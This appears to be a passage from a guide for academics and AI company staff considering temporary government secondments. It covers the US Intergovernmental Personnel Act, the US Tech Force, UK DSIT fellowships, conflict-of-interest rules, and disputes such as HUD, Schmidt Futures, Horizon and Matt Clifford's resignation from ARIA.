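Most of the evidence on how assignments affect careers comes from organisations that promote the assignments. In its toolkit, the Office of Evaluation Sciences tells potential assignees that they can publish in academic journals, build contacts across government and start collaborations that last for years. It tells universities that they will gain recognition and a better understanding of the IPA. These benefits are plausible, especially for academics who study public policy. But the toolkit doesn't compare assignees with similar researchers who stayed at their universities, and there seems to be no study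 of how assignments affect promotion, grants or publications.

Under Purdue University's rules, an academic on a part-time assignment cannot act as principal investigator on projects that her host agency funds, because of federal restrictions on representing an outside employer. A machine-learning professor with an NSF grant would have to resolve this before starting at NSF, and she might be better off at an agency that does not fund her.

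Geevarghese gives a fuller first-hand account than most. He found the work "intense" and felt an urgency to use "a window to make change". More than ten years later, he still valued what he had learnt about how government works from the inside. Similar accounts from people who worked on AI are scarce, and his comes from a guidebook that encourages agencies to use the IPA. As with the DSIT Fellowship, a candidate will learn more by talking to people who have recently completed an assignment.

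### Routes for company employees

The IPA does not cover companies. To qualify, an engineer at an AI company would first have to give up the job she wanted to protect and work in a career position at a university or nonprofit for at least 90 days.

Few agencies can offer real secondments to company staff. The Partnership for Public Service found in 2021 that Congress had created most exchange programmes for particular agencies. The Department of Homeland Security's Loaned Executive Program takes company staff as unpaid experts for up to a year, so their companies need to keep paying them. A Disney executive used it to advise the border agency on airport queues. A hiring rule called Schedule A(r) lets agencies set up exchanges with industry if OPM agrees, but the Partnership could not find an agency that had used it for this.

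The largest current route is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists for two years. It works with companies including OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, according to *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce* (Rogelberg, 2026). These companies can nominate their own employees and have agreed to consider hiring people full-time after they complete the programme. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wants private-sector workers to be able to spend a couple of years in government without committing to a long career there. Although OPM forbids the use of the IPA for career changes, it is promoting something close to a trial for engineers through the Tech Force.

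A company's agreement to consider an applicant is much weaker than a right to return. A nominee should ask her employer whether she would be on leave or have to resign, and whether she would keep her seniority and any unvested shares. She should also check what the work involves, because the Tech Force aims to improve the government's AI infrastructure, and a member may spend two years building software and have little to do with policy. If she wants to test a policy career, she would learn more from a term appointment in a policy office, even though she would probably have to resign or negotiate unpaid leave to take it.

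## Conflicts of interest when an outside employer keeps paying

Having a job to return to makes a secondment safer than resigning, but it also gives the secondee an outside interest. A professor who joins a research funder for a year knows her university will keep applying to it for grants. An engineer who advises officials on AI regulation will return to a company that has to comply with it. Even if both behave impeccably, other people may doubt their advice, and a firm right to return adds to the reasons for doubt.

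### US rules on pay, representation and financial interests

IPA assignees must follow the same criminal conflict-of-interest statutes as federal employees. *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Summary* (Cusick, 2006) explains how each statute applies to people on detail, who keep their home employer's terms of employment. Robert Cusick was then director of the Office of Government Ethics, which advises agencies on these laws.

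Section 209 forbids federal employees to take a salary, or a top-up to one, from anyone except the US government for their government work. That ban alone would rule out many details, but the section allows payments from state and local treasuries, which covers state universities. For other home employers, Cusick relied on informal advice from Justice Department lawyers, who reasoned that the IPA expressly lets the home employer pay some or all of the salary, so section 209 cannot forbid it. Cui and colleagues agree that this cost-sharing is lawful. The permission covers only the home employer, so a donor who paid an assignee directly could not rely on it.

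Under section 205, an assignee cannot represent anyone else before a federal agency or court in a matter that involves the US government, even unpaid. Section 203 stops her from taking a share of the fee when a colleague does the representing. For academics, the practical problem is grants. In Cusick's view, an assignee can write a grant application and appear on it as principal investigator if a colleague outside government signs and submits it. Purdue's rule for part-time assignees, described earlier, is stricter, so an academic should check with her university as well as the agency.

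Section 208 is the provision most likely to limit an assignee's daily work. She cannot take a substantial part in a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or her employer's. The ban also covers matters that would affect any organisation with which she is negotiating a job. An assignee who starts interviewing at an AI company during her assignment must recuse herself from matters that affect that company.

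A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or organisations, or on a small, identifiable group. A decision about which laboratory gets a contract clearly counts, while advice on whether the government should spend more on AI research is probably too broad. Rules for companies that train the most advanced AI models are harder to classify, because these companies are so few that they may form an identifiable group.

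Cui and colleagues describe a clear conflict of interest at the Defense Department. An assignee from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of procurement, about $11 million of which went to the laboratory. The office asked for a waiver only after the assignee had started work, and the department's inspector general said in 1997 that it should have obtained one beforehand.

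### Why part-time work can be harder to clear

An exemption from section 208 lets academics on leave from a university work on general policy that affects their university, as long as it does not affect that university differently from others of its kind. For example, a professor on full-time assignment could help write the rules for a grant programme to which her university applies.

A part-time assignee who still works for her university is not on leave, so she cannot use this exemption. A part-time assignment is a more cautious trial because it does less harm to her research, but it may keep her out of more of the policy work she came to try. The exemption applies only to higher education, so nonprofit staff cannot use it even if they are full-time.

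An agency can waive the conflict. Cusick reports that some agencies let assignees manage grants that involve their home institution if the grants are unrelated to their own work. Others refuse because they expect people to assume the assignee is loyal to her employer. A candidate should find out the agency's policy before she agrees to a part-time assignment.

Part-time work has one legal advantage, which is that sections 203 and 205 are much less restrictive for someone whose detail lasts 130 days or less in any 365-day period. Two days a week comes to at most about 104 days a year, while three comes to about 156 before subtracting holidays. An academic who needs to keep dealing with federal funders may therefore be better off working two days a week than three, although section 208 still applies to her.

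### The housing department case

The best-documented conflict of interest in an IPA assignment was at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In February 2011, HUD put the deputy director of the Council of Large Public Housing Authorities in charge of its policy division for public housing. The council is an industry body whose members manage 40% of the country's public housing. She remained the council's employee throughout the assignment and returned to it three years later.

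The conflict came from the job she was going back to rather than from her pay, because HUD reimbursed the council for her full salary and benefits. In *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Appointment Created an Inherent Conflict of Interest*, a memo from HUD's inspector general's office, Kirkland (2015) objected that the secondee was developing rules for the organisations her employer represented. She did not recuse herself from dealings with the council, and its director secretly copied her into letters to senior HUD officials. She also led a committee to loosen rules for housing authorities and hired a former colleague from the council, who served on it.

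HUD replied that the council had no financial interest in these policy matters. It also pointed out that the IPA rules allow agreements with advocacy groups and do not bar assignees from policy roles. Kirkland responded that the memo "did not allege violations of criminal conflict of interest statutes", but he thought she might have broken federal personnel rules by choosing two recruits in advance. HUD deserves much of the blame, because it had appointed her without an ethics review and had not given her the required ethics training.

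The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Management of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Agreements* (2016) covers all 21 of HUD's recent assignments. In one case, a HUD director asked a foundation to fund a post. The foundation gave a nonprofit $350,000, and the nonprofit hired someone to work there for the required 90 days and then move to HUD. The director did not tell the ethics lawyers where the money came from. When auditors told the lawyer who had reviewed the agreement, he called the arrangement "bizarre" and implied that he might have decided differently.

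HUD had also altered two agreements to avoid the standard certification that the assignee would return to their employer. One of these assignees resigned from his employer ten days into an extension, which made the agreement invalid. The auditors judged that $195,883 of HUD's payments to the employer was ineligible. Someone who treats an assignment as a trial can change her mind during it, but she should not sign the certification if she has already decided to leave.

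### The dispute over donors and AI policy

In AI policy, the main dispute has been about donors who fund the organisations that employ or pay temporary staff. It began with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who has invested in several AI companies. In March 2022, Politico reported that his philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One of them had become the office's chief of staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, reports that the office's lawyers had urged another to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded.

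Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint. The Daily Beast reported that she told Politico the office's legal team had noticed many staff with financial ties to Schmidt Futures and was "increasingly concerned" about the organisation's influence.

Schmidt Futures denied undue influence in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022). It said that the science office had been short of money for years and that government had used pooled philanthropic funding to staff agencies for more than 25 years. It was one of 20 contributors to a fund that the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, had set up to support fellowships in government. According to Schmidt Futures, a neutral party distributed the money, donors had no control over appointments or policies, and the science office made all its own decisions. It added that Politico had given no example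 of Schmidt Futures staff making a policy decision there.

In December 2022, Politico reported that Schmidt had helped fund more than two dozen officials through the federation. *Working the Refs*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, counted at least 24 fellows in government posts. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in January 2023. In his letter to the science office, Grassley (2023) quoted an internal email, first reported by Politico, in which a White House official wrote that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for one fellow. The email suggests that officials sometimes knew who was funding a particular person, which makes it harder to describe the federation's money as a neutral pool. It does not show that Schmidt Futures chose the fellow or influenced his work.

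Grassley asked for a list of the office's assignees, their agreements, and an account of how the office checked for conflicts of interest. He raised concerns about such conflicts but did not accuse any official of breaking the law.

A similar argument followed over the Horizon fellowship. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization had given OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, said that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder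 has a policy interest.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, told Politico that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risks. He also said Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing fellows, and called the idea that money motivated its funders or grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. One senator's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff.

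Politico did find a 2022 document saying that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold a particular worldview. The document is reasonable evidence that the funder hoped to attract people with similar concerns, but weak evidence that it controlled what they did in office. Section 208 does not apply to congressional staff, so Stretton was in effect asking for a stricter rule for them.

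In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, wrote to four agencies about their use of the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he asked whether they were using it to hire "Big Tech AI employees" temporarily. The IPA does not cover companies, so his argument was stronger on money that reached government through nonprofits. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that he wanted to know whether the administration had relied on technology moguls and their money to help write AI policy.

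Georgetown University paid Ben Buchanan while he worked on AI at the White House, and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents released in 2026 and reported by the Washington Examiner. His research centre at Georgetown depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy, which had given it $97 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. Buchanan said he had followed the rules and pointed out that both Biden and Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts. The newspaper acknowledged that these ties did not mean donors had dictated his views.

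There appears to be no public finding that anyone in these AI disputes broke a conflict-of-interest statute. The law may not cover the relationship that worries critics. Section 208 covers the finances of an assignee's employer, but it does not automatically cover those of a donor to that employer or of a company the donor has invested in. Donors can also lawfully influence policy by funding government experience for people who already agree with them. That is a fair reason to ask for public disclosure of funding, but it does not show that a particular fellow gave biased advice. A prospective fellow should still expect journalists to look up her funders, and she may have to answer for their investments even if she knew nothing about them.

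### UK rules and the copyright placements

The UK relies more on general duties. The Civil Service Code, which also binds DSIT secondees, forbids officials to use their position or official information to further their own interests or anyone else's. They also cannot disclose official information without permission, even after they leave. Separate Business Appointment Rules can delay or restrict an official's move to an outside employer. A secondee should ask her host how these rules apply to returning to her own employer and to joining a different one.

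DSIT also tells employers that a fellow will come back with a better understanding of "how to feed into policy work effectively". This is harmless if the employer is a university that wants its research to reach officials. But for a company that lobbies on AI, it is close to a promise of better lobbying, so the company and the secondee need to agree on what she can share.

Two placements in the 2026/27 round suggest how a host could balance outside interests. DSIT's copyright team wanted one adviser with a background in AI, including the most advanced models, and another with experience in the creative industries. AI developers want to train models on copyrighted work, while many writers, musicians and artists want to control that use or be paid for it. DSIT did not say it had paired the placements to balance these interests, but officials who hear from both advisers are less likely to mistake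 one industry's view for neutral expertise.

The balance between the two advisers would depend on DSIT filling both posts and giving them similar access to decisions. In its advertisement for the AI adviser, DSIT also described copyright as a "significant constraint" on AI training, which is closer to AI companies' view, although it said the government no longer had a preferred option. Pairing the advisers also doesn't remove either one's own conflict of interest. An AI adviser whose employer is being sued over its training data should stay out of advice that could affect the case, even with a second adviser in place.

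### Matt Clifford's resignation from ARIA

The limits of recusal became a public issue in the UK in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. He took a senior job at Anthropic and at first planned to remain chair. Anthropic had not seconded him to ARIA, and he was not trying out government, but his case raises the same question about divided interests because he would have held a public post and a job at an AI company at the same time.

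Officials learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). In August, they agreed that he would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, with safeguards to stop the company from gaining an advantage from ARIA's information.

Clifford's new job became public on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called it a "global lobbying role" and said that his staying on as ARIA's chair would create a "clear conflict of interest". In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, 2026), she asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve. Clifford resigned on 6 September, saying he did not want his work at Anthropic to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does".

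Clifford agreed to stay until 6 November, under stricter terms, while the government began looking for a successor. He had to step back from any decision that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly through the decision's effect on the wider AI sector. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during this period and had to report to the department every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards. McDonald was confident that these terms would work, and nothing in his letter suggests that Clifford had broken a rule.

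The first arrangement lasted only four days after the job became public. A secondee is much less prominent than the chair of a national agency, but private approval from officials may not settle the matter for her either. Recusal also disadvantages the host, since ARIA had to give up possible partnerships with a leading AI company for two months. If a secondee comes from an AI company, recusal terms as broad as Clifford's could rule out most of the work she came to try.

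### What to agree in writing

A prospective secondee should settle her recusals first, because they determine whether the placement is worth doing. The agreement should name the companies, funders and types of decision she will avoid, and who will handle that work instead. If the recusals cover half of the team's work, she should look for another team. She should also tell the host's ethics staff where her salary ultimately comes from, including any foundation that funds her post.

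She should then list her shares and options, including unvested ones, and ask whether she must sell any of them or recuse herself. In the US, selling can lead to a large capital gains tax bill, but a federal employee who sells to avoid a conflict can apply for a certificate of divestiture, which lets her defer the tax. Cusick says that people on an IPA appointment can get one but people on detail cannot. Someone with valuable shares from an earlier job at an AI company may therefore have a reason to prefer an appointment, despite its disadvantages for pay and pensions.

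Academics also need to agree on who will approve their publications and how long approval can take. US assignees cannot be paid for writing that is part of their government duties. A part-time assignee can sometimes be paid for writing she did in her own or her university's time, but not if the subject relates to her official work. An AI researcher should get permission before using anything she learned in government in a paper, even if she plans to leave out the confidential details.

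A secondee's employer should agree not to ask her about unpublished policy, bids or inspections, and her host should not expect her to reveal the employer's trade secrets. If the secondment is part-time, separate laptops and accounts will help, as will a rule about which of her employer's meetings she skips.

Finally, she and her employer should agree what she will do when she returns. Former US assignees can never represent anyone before the government in a specific case, such as a contract or grant, in which they took a substantial part. If a case was only under their official responsibility during their last year, the ban lasts two years. Some senior assignees also cannot represent anyone before their old agency on any matter for a year, and a high university salary can help put an academic in this group. An employer that expects her to lead its dealings with that agency after she returns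 should know about these restrictions before it agrees to the secondment.
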